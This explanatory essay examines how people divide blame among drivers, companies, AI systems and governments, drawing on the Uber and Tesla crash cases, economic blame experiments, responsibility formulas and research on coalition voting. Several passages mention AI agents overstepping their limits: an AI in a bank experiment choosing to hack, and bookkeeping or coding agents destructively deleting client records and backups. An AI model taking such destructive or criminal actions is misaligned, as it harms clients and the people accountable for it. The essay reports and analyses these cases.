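In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Television stations and websites repeatedly showed footage of Vasquez looking down just before the impact. Within days, Elish reports, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

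Two months later, federal investigators published a preliminary report on the software. The system had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The Volvo's own safety features would probably have stopped the car, but they were off while Uber's software was driving. The European Transport Safety Council, in *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash*, adds that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash.

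The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk. The board's chairman criticised the company more harshly, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that didn't put safety first (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver*, 2019).

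Prosecutors had already said that Uber was not criminally liable. Houck's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts that Uber settled quickly with Herzberg's family. Vasquez, however, did not learn until 2020 that she would be charged with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she was sentenced to three years' supervised probation.

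Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have braked and watching the road was her job. But people are known to do that job badly, and the NTSB found that Uber had no adequate way of dealing with drivers who stop paying attention because the automation usually works. Vasquez and Uber both contributed to Herzberg's death, but only Vasquez got a criminal record.

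### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the fault differently for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

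Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. The jury found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) concludes that blaming the driver worked "to some extent", but Tesla still had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

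The verdict still stands, but it isn't final. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the Washington Legal Foundation, a legal group that supports Tesla, argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that there is no basis for punitive damages when the jury held McGee, the driver, primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, still listed the appeal as pending in August on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Outside the courts, a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such driving systems died in committee in March 2026, according to the trade site Electrek.

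Awad and Levine had warned that juries would tend to let carmakers off when both the driver and the machine made mistakes. The Florida jury put twice as much fault on the driver as on Tesla, but still found Tesla partly at fault. It had also seen far more than a news reader would, including internal Tesla evidence and the company's marketing of Autopilot. Arizona's prosecutors in the Tempe case had to decide whether a company had committed a crime, while the Florida jurors could assign it a percentage of the fault, so the contrast between the two cases doesn't show that attitudes have changed.

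Sometimes the nearest human was in control. CarComplaints.com's *Benavides v. Tesla* reports that Tesla argued McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator, but the jury still held the company partly responsible. In another case, a Tesla crashed into a Texas family's home and killed a grandmother. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. If that finding holds, it would be a mistake to treat this driver as a moral crumple zone.

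### Why people sometimes blame the AI more

In Carro and Lagnado's bank experiments, when an AI chose to hack, people blamed it more than Brown, the user who had asked it for money. Brown had a different role from the loan officers and drivers, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings on them. He made a request and went about his day, and nobody had asked him to supervise the AI. Under the Path Model, a loan officer or safety driver is easier to blame for an unintended harm because they have a duty to catch mistakes.

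The AI's apparent autonomy also matters. The hacking AI clearly chose to commit a crime, while the lending AI did nothing that participants could identify. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people blamed a robot almost as much as its human partner if the story presented it as autonomous, and only about as much as the surroundings if it did not. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that future studies test whether the effect they found reverses when an organisation gives an AI broad authority.

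Finally, people can blame a company only if they can see its part in the event. Carro and Lagnado's participants could blame the developer only in the stories that included one, and the Benavides jury examined Tesla's conduct at trial. In Tempe, the public saw video of Vasquez two months before it could read about Uber's software. No experiment described here varied all three factors together, so it is hard to say which matters most.

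These factors suggest that an AI agent's user will attract more blame if her employer makes her supervise it. Suppose the accounting firm responds to the lost records by requiring the employee to approve everything the bookkeeping agent does. Her duty is now explicit, the agent looks less autonomous, and the client can see her name on the approval, even though she may still be unable to prevent another deletion.

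### Whether oversight gives people power or only exposure

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how software that limits overseers' choices affects their sense of responsibility. They had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each time, the participant saw six actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A support system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or one.

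Participants given only one option made better and faster decisions but felt much less responsible for a crash. They could still refuse the option, but that wouldn't have saved the drone. Across the whole experiment, participants rejected all the options offered in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and argue that it shouldn't satisfy laws that require human oversight. An overseer in this position could easily become a scapegoat.

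Participants with two, four or six options felt about equally responsible. The researchers had rigged the last emergency so that every action led to a crash, and they asked about responsibility just afterwards. These participants felt responsible even though no button could have prevented the crash they had just seen. They may also have been thinking of earlier rounds, where their choices did matter. Still, the result suggests that overseers can't always tell whether they have real control, and an outsider who knows only that somebody pressed a button is in a worse position to judge.

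The participants who had lost their choice did not hold the developer any more responsible than the other participants did. The study measured how overseers judged themselves and others, so it can't show how the public would divide the blame. It also didn't cover the deployer, which usually decides how much choice an overseer gets.

Whether it is fair to blame the bookkeeping employee depends largely on what the approval screen shows. If it lists the files the agent is about to delete and lets her keep any of them, she can prevent the loss, and it is fair to blame her for carelessness if she doesn't. If it asks her to approve 300 unspecified changes by noon, she has almost no control over the outcome, but the firm has a record that she agreed. Lawmakers can settle some questions of responsibility in advance, as the UK has tried to do for self-driving vehicles by making a named company responsible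 for how the car drives.

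## How blame is divided among joint decision-makers

An employee who has to approve the bookkeeping agent's deletions shares the decision with the agent, which suggests them, and the firm, which set the agent's limits. Economists and political scientists have run experiments on how people divide blame for joint decisions. In most of them, participants deduct money from the decision-makers' pay, so the results show how people punish as well as what they say to researchers.

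### Voting on other people's money

In a dictator game, a standard economics experiment, one person divides a sum of money and the others must accept the result. *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers* (Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson, 2015) turned this into a collective dictator game, partly to understand how voters judge coalition governments.

Their first experiment had 96 participants in four sessions of 20 rounds each. In each round, the computer picked five decision-makers at random and gave them £23 or £25 to divide between themselves and everyone else in the session. It also gave them unequal shares of the votes. In the most lopsided version they held 53%, 29%, 10%, 6% and 2%, and in the most even version they held between 17% and 23% each. One of the five, also picked at random, proposed how much the decision-makers would keep. A proposal needed at least 51% of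 the votes to pass, and if three in a row failed, nobody received anything.

Each recipient then had 30 points to deduct from the decision-makers, at no cost. If every recipient deducted all 30 points from the same decision-maker, that decision-maker forfeited £3. In the main version, recipients knew who had made the proposal and how many votes each decision-maker had, but not who had voted for it.

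Recipients deducted more when the decision-makers kept more. When the group kept £15 or more, most recipients concentrated their deductions on the proposer, even if someone else had the most votes. They took vote shares into account in only 24% of cases, and in about half of those they considered only who had the most votes.

Duch and colleagues also estimated how recipients would split their 30 points if the group kept £20. In the version with the most unequal votes, a member with 2% of the votes received about 20% of the punishment if they made the proposal and almost none otherwise. The member with 53% received nearly all of the punishment if they made the proposal and about 85% if they didn't. A large enough share of the votes can therefore attract more punishment than making the proposal does. Among members other than the largest vote-holder, having more votes didn't reliably bring more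 punishment.

Someone with 53% of the votes can also veto any proposal, but Duch and colleagues found no sign that recipients punished veto power separately. The test was weak because the only person with a veto always had the most votes too and could pass a proposal alone. Nobody in the game was like the bookkeeping employee, who could stop a plan but not make one.

Recipients might have blamed the proposer because they understood the game's strategy. If the third proposal failed, everyone would get nothing, so the other decision-makers had a reason to accept almost any offer. A second experiment, with 24 participants, sometimes removed this pressure by giving everyone an equal split if an unfair proposal failed. This change made little difference, and recipients deducted 13 to 15 points on average from someone who proposed an unfair split, even when the others voted it down.

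They could also have been venting their anger on an obvious target. In a third experiment, 1,004 people in the UK guessed how five decision-makers had divided £30 between an animal shelter and a soup kitchen, and earned more for accurate guesses. Participants expected the result to be closer to what the proposer wanted, so people do seem to believe that proposers have more influence. Duch and colleagues suggest that the proposer also looks the most active. People tend to judge a harmful act more severely than a failure to prevent harm, and the other decision-makers only respond to the proposal.

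### Casting the deciding vote

When people vote one after another, everyone can see who cast the deciding vote. That person is called the pivotal voter. In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014) put 144 participants into groups of three voters and three receivers. The voters voted in turn for either an equal split, with 5 points for each person, or an unequal one, with 9 points for each voter and 1 for each receiver. One receiver could then give up one point to deduct up to 7 points from the voters.

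When the unequal split won, receivers deducted an average of 2.12 points from the pivotal voter and 1.72 from the other voter who had helped it win. They deducted 0.86 from someone who voted for it after it had already won, and 0.15 from someone who voted against it. Some voters expected this, and about a fifth of those who wanted the unequal split voted against it when they could leave the deciding vote to somebody else.

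Later experiments make the pivotal voter look less important. In *Blame and praise* (Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues, 2025), five people voted in turn. Voting for the unfair split added about 0.8 points to a voter's punishment, and casting the deciding vote added almost 0.6 more. Recipients punished the initiator, the first person to vote for the unfair split, no more than the second. Recipients who could reward as well as punish did not single out the pivotal voter. Some recipients hardly punished anyone, some targeted the pivotal voter, and others punished everybody who had voted for the unfair split. Each version of the experiment had only 30 recipients, so the size of each group is uncertain.

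*An experimental study on responsibility attribution in sequential decision-making* (Kraus, 2023) extended the three-voter game but could not reproduce the extra punishment for the pivotal voter. Receivers punished voters for voting unkindly, whether or not their vote was decisive. Kraus also preselected one option as a default. Receivers punished voters less for choosing it, but this difference did not hold up once she controlled for other motives.

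Caputo and Duch (2024), in *Pivotal Decision Maker, Agenda Power and Collective Responsibility Attribution*, added a proposer to the same game. One of the three voters first chose which two of three possible splits the group would vote on. In this version, recipients did not punish the pivotal voter more than others who had voted the same way.

Recipients punished proposers who had offered only the two least fair splits. Even when such a proposer then voted for the fairer of the two, recipients deducted 1.29 points, compared with 0.31 from others who voted the same way. Proposers who had put the equal split on the ballot received no extra punishment. People seem to resent whoever removed the fair option, and the deciding vote seems to matter more when nobody on the committee chose the options.

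### A formula for shared responsibility

The experiments show how people divide blame, but not whether they divide it sensibly. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a standard for comparison. The usual test of causation gives only a yes or a no, so the two computer scientists also ask how close a party came to making the difference. They define responsibility as

1 / (k + 1),

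where k is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the party's act decisive. If no such changes exist, the party's responsibility is zero.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. If one supporter had voted the other way, the candidate would still have won 10–1. But if five others had already switched, the vote would have stood at 6–5, and that supporter's switch would have changed the winner. So k, the number of other votes that must change first, is 5, and each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, any one supporter's switch would change the winner, so k is 0 and each of the six has a responsibility of 1.

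The scores don't have to add up to 1, so holding one person responsible doesn't leave less responsibility for the others. In the 11–0 vote, the result would have been the same without any one supporter. Under the formula, this many-hands excuse reduces each supporter's responsibility but doesn't remove it.

The table applies the formula to the four ways the unequal split could win in the three-voter game, and compares the results with what receivers did. Each row lists the voters from first to third.

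| Votes | Responsibility under the formula | Average points deducted |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal, unequal, unequal | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1.50, 1.85, 0.86 |
| Unequal, unequal, equal | 1, 1, 0 | 1.86, 1.92, 0.26 |
| Unequal, equal, unequal | 1, 0, 1 | 1.68, 0.07, 2.39 |
| Equal, unequal, unequal | 0, 1, 1 | 0.11, 1.83, 2.33 |

Consistent with the formula, receivers thought people who voted for the equal split deserved little or no punishment. But they also cared about the order of the votes, which the formula ignores when applied in this way. The formula halves the second voter's responsibility when a third supporter makes the vote unanimous, but receivers only reduced that voter's deduction from 1.92 to 1.85.

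Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility a party should expect to bear given what it knows before it acts. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one of them has a live bullet but not which one. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have none, but each has a blame of 1/10. The calculation can also use what someone ought to have known, such as the side effects a doctor could have looked up. If the bookkeeping employee had reason to expect one disaster in 1,000 tidying jobs, her blame would be 0.001. If the firm should have known that the rate was one in 20, its blame would be 0.05, although both had a responsibility of 1.

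### Handing the decision to somebody else

Decision-makers can also try to avoid blame by letting someone else choose. In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), one player could choose between an equal split and one that favoured himself and a second player at the expense of two others. He could also delegate the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. When the second player chose the unfair split, the victims mainly punished that player and barely punished the one who had delegated. Players delegated three times as often when the victims could punish as when they couldn't.

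Delegation shifted less blame when the first player handed the choice to a die instead of a person, though it still shifted some. It also shifted slightly less when delegating was the only way to get the unfair split. Over ten rounds, victims didn't start punishing delegators more, and players delegated more often.

In all these versions, the delegator gave up control. Bartling and Fischbacher also describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) in which the delegator kept much of it. A dictator could keep $10 instead of sharing it with a recipient, or could take the money from an intermediary, who then had less to share. Even dictators who took the full $10 from the intermediary, leaving nothing to share, were punished less than those who kept the money directly. Observers could punish only the dictator, so the experiment shows that the dictator's blame shrank but not whether it moved to the intermediary.

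Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, notes that people in several experiments shifted responsibility to agents who were effectively powerless. He questions whether these experiments measure blame, because participants may not think an unequal split of money is wrong. The same objection applies to the voting games. Most people would more readily agree that destroying a client's records is a harm, so they could divide the blame for it differently.

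An attempt to shift blame can also backfire. *Shifting Blame?* describes an experiment in which either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announced an unfair split. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson made the announcement. A firm that sends its software supplier to explain the lost records might therefore increase the punishment both receive.

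Delegating a choice is different from having someone carry out a choice already made. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) draws this distinction between deciding and implementing. In one experiment, participants read about an oil spill in which one company had made the decisions about a faulty rig and another had installed it. They held the company that made the decisions more responsible. This fits the bank experiments, where participants put most of the blame on the user if he had ordered the hacking and on the AI if it had chosen to hack.

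### Whom each rule picks in the bookkeeping case

Suppose the agent lists files to delete, the employee approves the list, and the client's records disappear. The experiments suggest several rules the client might use to divide the blame, and whom he blames depends on which rule he uses.

| Rule | Party | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blame the proposer | The agent, or its developer if the client won't blame software | The agent came up with the deletion |
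| Blame the party with the most say | The firm | It chose the agent, its permissions and the approval process |
| Blame the pivotal party | The employee | Her approval was the last chance to stop the deletion |
| Blame the initiator | The developer | It released a model that sometimes deletes too much |
| Use Chockler and Halpern's formula | All of them equally | The records would have survived if any one of them had acted differently |

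These assignments are inferences, because no experiment described here tested the rules on an AI supply chain. The developer, the firm and the employee never vote, and they contribute in different ways at different times. The client could reasonably fill in some rows differently. For example, he might regard the firm's decision to use an agent as the proposal that mattered, and then he would blame the firm under both of the first two rules.

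The pivotal party is also hard to identify because, as Bhatia and colleagues point out, it is often unclear after a real disaster when the outcome became unavoidable. If the firm had working backups, the employee's approval wouldn't have made the loss unavoidable. In the PocketOS case, the loss depended on a cloud host whose system deleted the backups along with the live data.

The delegation experiments suggest that the firm could shift some blame by letting the agent choose which files to delete. How much probably depends on whether the client sees the agent as more like a person or more like a die. If the firm chose the files and the agent only deleted them, the oil-rig result suggests that most of the blame would stay with the firm.

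The client may know too little to apply any of these rules, but this is unlikely to make him more forgiving. In some rounds of the collective dictator game, recipients knew neither the vote shares nor who had made the proposal. They still used an average of 26.7 of their 30 punishment points, compared with 29.2 when they had full information, and the difference was not statistically significant. Punishing was free, which made it easy to punish indiscriminately, and a client can likewise post an angry review of an accounting firm for almost nothing.

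## What elections show about spread-out responsibility

Voters have less freedom to punish than the recipients in the collective dictator game. A voter who wants to punish a government can only give her single vote to another party or stay at home. If she doubts that the government was in control, she may not bother. Political scientists have spent more than thirty years testing whether voters punish governments less when several parties share control, and they still disagree.

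### Why the economy cost some governments votes and not others

By the early 1990s, researchers had shown that growth, inflation and unemployment affected governments' popularity in many democracies. But when they compared election results across countries, they found weak and inconsistent effects. Powell and Whitten (1993), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, argued that the comparisons had left out political differences between countries. Voters have a reason to punish a government for a recession only if they think it was running the economy, and that is easier to believe in some countries than in others.

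Powell and Whitten built an index of this clarity of responsibility from five features of a country's politics. The first two are coalition government, in which several parties share the cabinet, and minority government, which needs votes from parties outside the cabinet. The third is party cohesion, because it is hard to say what the government decided if its own members vote against it. The last two are the opposition's share of legislative committee chairs and its strength in a second chamber. Both can give the opposition influence over the government's laws, which lets each side blame the other for the result.

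In *Power Reveals*, Larsen (2017) writes that a British prime minister in a crisis can rely on a majority in the House of Commons to pass whatever law she thinks best, while an American president has to bargain with a House and a Senate that may want the plan to fail. Larsen also quotes Alexander Hamilton, who warned in the 1780s that when several people share executive power, they shift blame to one another "with so much dexterity" that the public can't tell who was at fault.

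Powell and Whitten analysed 102 elections in 19 industrialised democracies. They found that voters held governing parties responsible for the economy only where it was clear who controlled policy.

*Divided We Fall* (2009) covers 145 elections in 17 parliamentary democracies between 1965 and 1997 and groups the countries using Powell and Whitten's classification. In the ten high-clarity countries, including Britain, Canada and Japan, governing parties lost significantly more votes when unemployment was higher. In the seven low-clarity countries, including Italy, Germany and the Netherlands, unemployment had no significant effect.

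Ireland had high clarity of responsibility and 16.8% unemployment before its 1987 election. In the paper's model, each point of unemployment reduced the Irish government's vote share by an estimated 0.56 percentage points, or 9.4 points altogether. Its actual loss was 15.1 points. If Ireland's clarity score had been much lower, the estimated effect of unemployment would not have been statistically distinguishable from zero.

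### How to test whether clarity matters

The claim is that clarity changes the effect of the economy on the vote. Researchers can test it with a regression of this form:

change in incumbent vote = a + b × growth + c × clarity + d × (growth × clarity)

One extra point of growth changes the governing parties' vote by b + d × clarity. The coefficient b is the effect of growth when clarity is zero, and d is how much that effect increases per unit of clarity. If d is zero, voters respond to growth equally at every level of clarity. For Powell and Whitten's theory to hold, d must be positive. The other two coefficients matter less here. The expected change in the governing parties' vote when growth and clarity are both zero is a, and the effect of clarity when growth is zero is c.

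In an invented example, a = −3, b = 0.2, c = 0 and d = 0.4, and clarity runs from 0 to 3. When clarity is 0, a government loses 2.6 points if the economy grows by 2% and 3.4 points if it shrinks by 2%. When clarity is 3, it loses 0.2 points with the same growth and 5.8 with the same contraction. The first government therefore loses 0.8 points more in the bad year than in the good one, and the second loses 5.6 more. Low clarity reduces a government's losses in bad years, but it also reduces the credit the government gets in good ones.

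Many researchers have instead divided countries into high-clarity and low-clarity groups and estimated the economy's effect on the vote in each. Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2017), in *Rules, Institutions and the Economic Vote*, criticise the field for relying on these split samples. An effect can be statistically significant in one group but not in the other even when the two estimates are close, perhaps because one group has fewer elections.

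A similar problem affects the main argument of *Divided We Fall*, which is that voters also need a credible alternative. If so, a government should lose more votes over unemployment when it faces one united opposition party than when it faces several small ones. The paper's estimates for the high-clarity countries show the opposite. They put the effect of each point of unemployment on the government's vote at −0.339 − 0.082 × N, where N is the effective number of opposition parties, a count that gives larger parties more weight. For each point of unemployment, the government loses about 0.4 points of the vote if it faces one opposition party and about 0.6 if it faces three of equal size.

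The paper nevertheless treats this result as support, because the estimate is significant only when N is below about 2.5. But above that point, the estimated effect became less certain without shrinking. The paper's analysis of all 145 elections together also relies on where the estimate is significant. This is weak evidence that voters need a credible alternative, though they may well need one.

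### Whether the finding holds up

Royed, Leyden and Borrelli retested Powell and Whitten's claim in *Is 'Clarity of Responsibility' Important for Economic Voting?* (2000). Duch and Stevenson report that the three found little support for it and even claimed there was more economic voting under coalitions than under single-party governments. Harvey Palmer and Guy Whitten defended the original finding in what Duch and Stevenson call a rigorous rebuttal. Royed and colleagues replied in *More Smoke, No Substance* (2003) that this defence distracted readers from the main issue of whether solid evidence existed at all.

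In *The Economic Vote*, Duch and Stevenson later reviewed the evidence from election results and called it "fragile", both for clarity of responsibility and for economic voting across countries in general. They also cited two conflicting analyses: one of 27 elections found an economic vote, while another of 197 found a very weak one at best. With so few elections, each affected by its own scandals and crises, a different choice of countries or measures can easily change the result.

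Part of the trouble may be that early indexes gave each country a fairly fixed score. *Divided We Fall* classes Sweden as a high-clarity country, but before Sweden's 1979 election, a party with 39 of the 349 seats in parliament was governing alone and needed other parties' votes to pass anything. Nadeau, Niemi and Yoshinaka (2002) built an index that combines long-term institutions with medium-term and short-term factors, so a country's score can change over time. They found a strong relationship between clarity and economic voting in surveys from eight European countries over 16 years.

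Hobolt, Tilley and Banducci (2013), in *Clarity of responsibility*, separated a country's formal institutions from the cohesion of the government in office. In surveys from 27 European countries, they found that voters' ability to hold a government to account depended mainly on whether it was identifiable and cohesive, and that formal institutions had no direct effect. The pattern held for public services as well as the economy. If they are right, Powell and Whitten's index mixes features that matter with others that don't.

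Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck are more sceptical. They pooled 474 elections in OECD countries and tested objective indicators of clarity, separately and in two indexes, one for institutional rules and one for patterns of power. They saw some signs that the economic vote differed between high-clarity and low-clarity settings, but neither the rules nor the power patterns significantly changed the effect of growth on the vote.

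Their conclusion doesn't necessarily contradict Hobolt's. Surveys record what each voter thinks of the government's performance, while studies of election totals combine millions of voters and use economic growth as a stand-in for their differing views. A cohesive government probably attracts more credit and blame, but it is riskier to predict the swing that a particular constitution will produce.

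A government with more control over the economy may not face more economic voting. A government that has been in power for years is more responsible for the state of the economy, so voters might judge it more by current conditions. But voters also know more about a long-serving government, so they learn less about it from another year of growth figures. In *Incumbent Tenure Crowds Out Economic Voting*, Larsen (2021) found that the second effect is stronger. In sixty surveys from ten countries, voters' views of the economy had a larger effect on support for inexperienced governments than for experienced ones. A Danish reform that moved some voters into municipalities with new leaders provides better evidence of cause and effect, and those voters responded more strongly to the local economy.

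### Presidents who can't run again

Valdini and Lewis-Beck (2018), in *Economic Voting in Latin America*, argue that the European index fits the region poorly because voters there tend to hold the president responsible for the economy, whatever the balance of parties in the legislature, and because parties come and go. Valdini and Lewis-Beck therefore tested other rules, using 93 presidential elections in 18 countries and the kind of interaction equation set out above.

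Term limits gave the clearest result. When the sitting president could run again, each extra percentage point of economic growth in the year before the election added about 1.9 percentage points to the governing party's vote. When the law barred the president from running, growth made almost no difference. Voters seem to have credited or blamed the departing president rather than the party, even though the party was running in both cases. An AI company that dismisses an executive or retires a model after an accident might similarly avoid some of the blame, though none of these studies tested that.

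Clarity of responsibility explains other results less well. Valdini and Lewis-Beck expected powerful regional governments to blur responsibility and weaken the economic vote, but the economic vote was stronger where regions had more power. It was also stronger where governments restricted the press more, which is odd if voters need information to decide whom to hold responsible.

By contrast, *A research note on accountability and institutional clarity* finds that the division of power between levels of government and the division within one level both affect how much satisfaction with the economy raises support for governing parties. Perhaps regional power has a different effect in countries where voters focus on a president.

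### Confusion and weak evidence

Powell and Whitten argue that voters can't tell which party ran the economy, so they don't know whom to punish. If that is right, better information should restore the punishment.

Duch and Stevenson base a different explanation on the selection account, in which voters treat the economy as evidence of a government's competence. A bad year is weaker evidence about each party in a three-party coalition than about a party governing alone, because any one of the three may have done its part well. On this account, voters should give the economy less weight under a coalition even if they know exactly which party controlled what, so publishing a diagram of who does what would change little.

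An accounting client could have either problem. If he doesn't know that another company built the model behind the bookkeeping agent, someone can tell him. If he knows every company involved but sees only that his records are gone, he needs evidence of what each company did to tell which was careless. A log might show, for example, that the agent had asked for confirmation and the firm had switched that feature off. Voters rarely get evidence that specific about a recession.

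### Weaker punishment and misdirected punishment

When several parties share control, voters can punish all of them less or punish the wrong one. Most studies of election results can't detect misplaced punishment because they measure the combined vote of all the governing parties. If voters blame the prime minister's party for a junior partner's mistake, the combined vote may hardly change.

Duch and Falcó-Gimeno (2021), in *Collective Decision Making and the Economic Vote*, used surveys from 28 democracies between 1988 and 2010 to study how voters assign responsibility for the economy within coalitions. They found that voters direct the economic vote towards the prime minister's party, much as the players in the dictator game punished the proposer. Voters also hold the finance minister's party responsible, depending on how much power over the agenda the coalition seems to give it. So a coalition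 as a whole may lose fewer votes over a recession while the prime minister's party still takes most of the blame.

Some people may not vote when responsibility is unclear. *Who is responsible? The effect of clarity of responsibility on voter turnout* (2019) covers 396 elections in 34 established democracies and finds that turnout is lower where responsibility is less clear. The paper's explanation is that people see less point in voting when they can't tell who is responsible. Countries with low clarity differ in other ways too, so the link may not be causal. People who stay at home haven't moved their blame to another party, and the government faces fewer voters who might remove it.

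Weaker punishment isn't always a mistake. Larsen points out that voters who judge a government by results it could barely influence risk treating a good but unlucky government like a bad but lucky one. A government with little control over the economy should lose fewer votes over it. Likewise, an accounting firm that had no way to limit what its agent could delete should get less blame for the deletions. Leniency is more likely to be a mistake when each company had real control over part of the system and outsiders can't see which part failed.

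### How an AI supply chain compares

An AI supply chain resembles a low-clarity government in some ways but not others. The comparisons in the table are analogies, because none of these election studies covers AI companies.

| Feature of the supply chain | Nearest feature of a government | Likely effect on clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies build and run one agent | Coalition | Lowers it |
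| A developer supplies a software company, which supplies the deployer | Power divided between national and regional government | Lowers it |
| An employee or outside reviewer has to approve the agent's actions | Opposition with control of committees or a second chamber | Lowers it |
| One company builds the model and runs the agent | Single-party majority | Raises it |
| One developer's name dominates the news | Well-known prime minister's party | Makes responsibility look clear, whether or not it is |
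| Logs record what the agent did and who allowed it | No close equivalent | Raises it, if outsiders can see the logs |

The PocketOS deletion has features of both kinds. Four companies had a part in it, which could spread the blame thinly, as in a coalition. But TechSpot's headline named Claude, Anthropic's model, and readers had to read further to learn how Railway stored its backups. If people treat AI companies as they treat coalition partners, the company with the famous model will get more blame than the others, even if another company could have prevented the loss more easily. Weak punishment for every company is more likely when a little-known vendor has assembled the agent from several suppliers' parts.

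The election studies may also overstate how much an AI company gains from sharing control. A voter has one vote, so if she uses it to punish one party, she can't also use it to punish another. The accounting client can leave the firm, complain publicly about the developer and support a lawsuit against both. His loss is also much easier to trace than a recession, which has thousands of causes and no log of how they led to it.

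His biggest weakness may be that he has no alternative. If every accounting firm in his town runs agents on the same model, he can punish his own firm by leaving it, but his fees will still help pay the model's developer. He would be like a voter who can replace her local council, but only with another run by the same national party. Larsen's results suggest that timing also matters. One deletion may lose a developer few customers after years of safe operation, but could lose it many if the company is new.

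## Why the wrong party is blamed

People make an attribution error when they hold a party responsible for an outcome it did not control, or overlook the party that did control it. The accounting client could make this error because he doesn't know who controlled the bookkeeping agent, already distrusts one of the companies involved, or is angry about a loss that nobody could have prevented. Political scientists have looked for all three kinds of error in voters.

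### Not knowing who is in control

Commuters know when their train is late, but they may not know which politician to hold responsible. In *How Attribution Inhibits Accountability*, de Benedictis-Kessner (2018) tested this on riders of the MBTA, Boston's transit system, by linking their trip records to surveys of their opinions.

In a later book draft, *Why We Can't Have Nice Things (in American Cities)* (2025), he describes a survey of 934 riders from March 2015. For subway passengers, he used fare card and train data to find when each person entered the station, when the next train came and how long the journey took. He counted any time lost against the schedule as delay. Riders with longer delays were less satisfied with their trip, so they had noticed the poor service. But they approved of their mayor about as much as other riders did, even though local governments help to fund and oversee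 the MBTA.

That summer he surveyed 1,082 riders, each of whom first read one of two texts. One described local governments' role in funding and controlling the MBTA, and the other described how weather affects trains and buses. Among riders who read about the weather, delays were again unrelated to approval of the mayor. Among those who read about local government, riders with longer delays approved of their mayor less. A delay of 6.3 minutes, compared with none, lowered approval by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

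The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. He could use only about 275 of the responses, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant only after he adjusted for riders' demographics. He also measured approval rather than votes.

It is also debatable whether the informed riders blamed the right politician. The state's governor and transport secretary appoint the MBTA's general manager, the federal government provides much of its money, and a private company runs the commuter trains. Riders blamed local government after reading about it, and they might have blamed the governor if the text had been about the governor. Similarly, if the accounting client heard only about the developer's part in the deletion, he could blame the developer for a mistake that was mostly the firm's, and a company could exploit that.

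News coverage can also lead people to blame the wrong party. In San Francisco, voters removed the district attorney, Chesa Boudin, in a 2022 recall election after a campaign dominated by crime. A district attorney prosecutes suspects but doesn't run the police, and the mayor, London Breed, had far more authority over them. de Benedictis-Kessner found that the San Francisco Chronicle's crime coverage had shifted towards Boudin in the years before the vote, which may have led readers to blame him and overlook Breed. The coverage could also have followed existing public anger. Across American cities, he found that rising crime lost incumbents votes only where the local press covered local politics more.

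People who don't know who is responsible can also blame the wrong level of government. In *Attribution Errors in Federalist Systems* (2017), Sances found that after Massachusetts voters approved increases in their own local property taxes, the president's party lost votes there at the next presidential election. Presidents don't set local property taxes, and the voters had agreed to these increases themselves, but they seem to have taken out their annoyance on the country's best-known office.

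People don't always hold the person in charge most responsible, though. Albrecht, Korac and colleagues (2025), in *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes*, surveyed 2,277 people in Germany about a city where satisfaction with street cleanliness had either risen or fallen. Participants weren't told how much the mayor or the cleaning service had contributed. They held the cleaning service more responsible than the mayor in both cases, but they held the mayor more responsible when satisfaction rose than when it fell.

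Whom people blame may depend on whom they had the chance to judge, as in the bank experiments. The Germans rated the mayor and the cleaners side by side, while the Massachusetts voters had a ballot that included a presidential race. The accounting client may know only the firm's name, because it is the one on his invoices. If he has also read about the developer in the news, he may blame the developer for everything involving its model. In either case, he would probably change his mind if he learned who had set the agent's permissions and who could have changed them.

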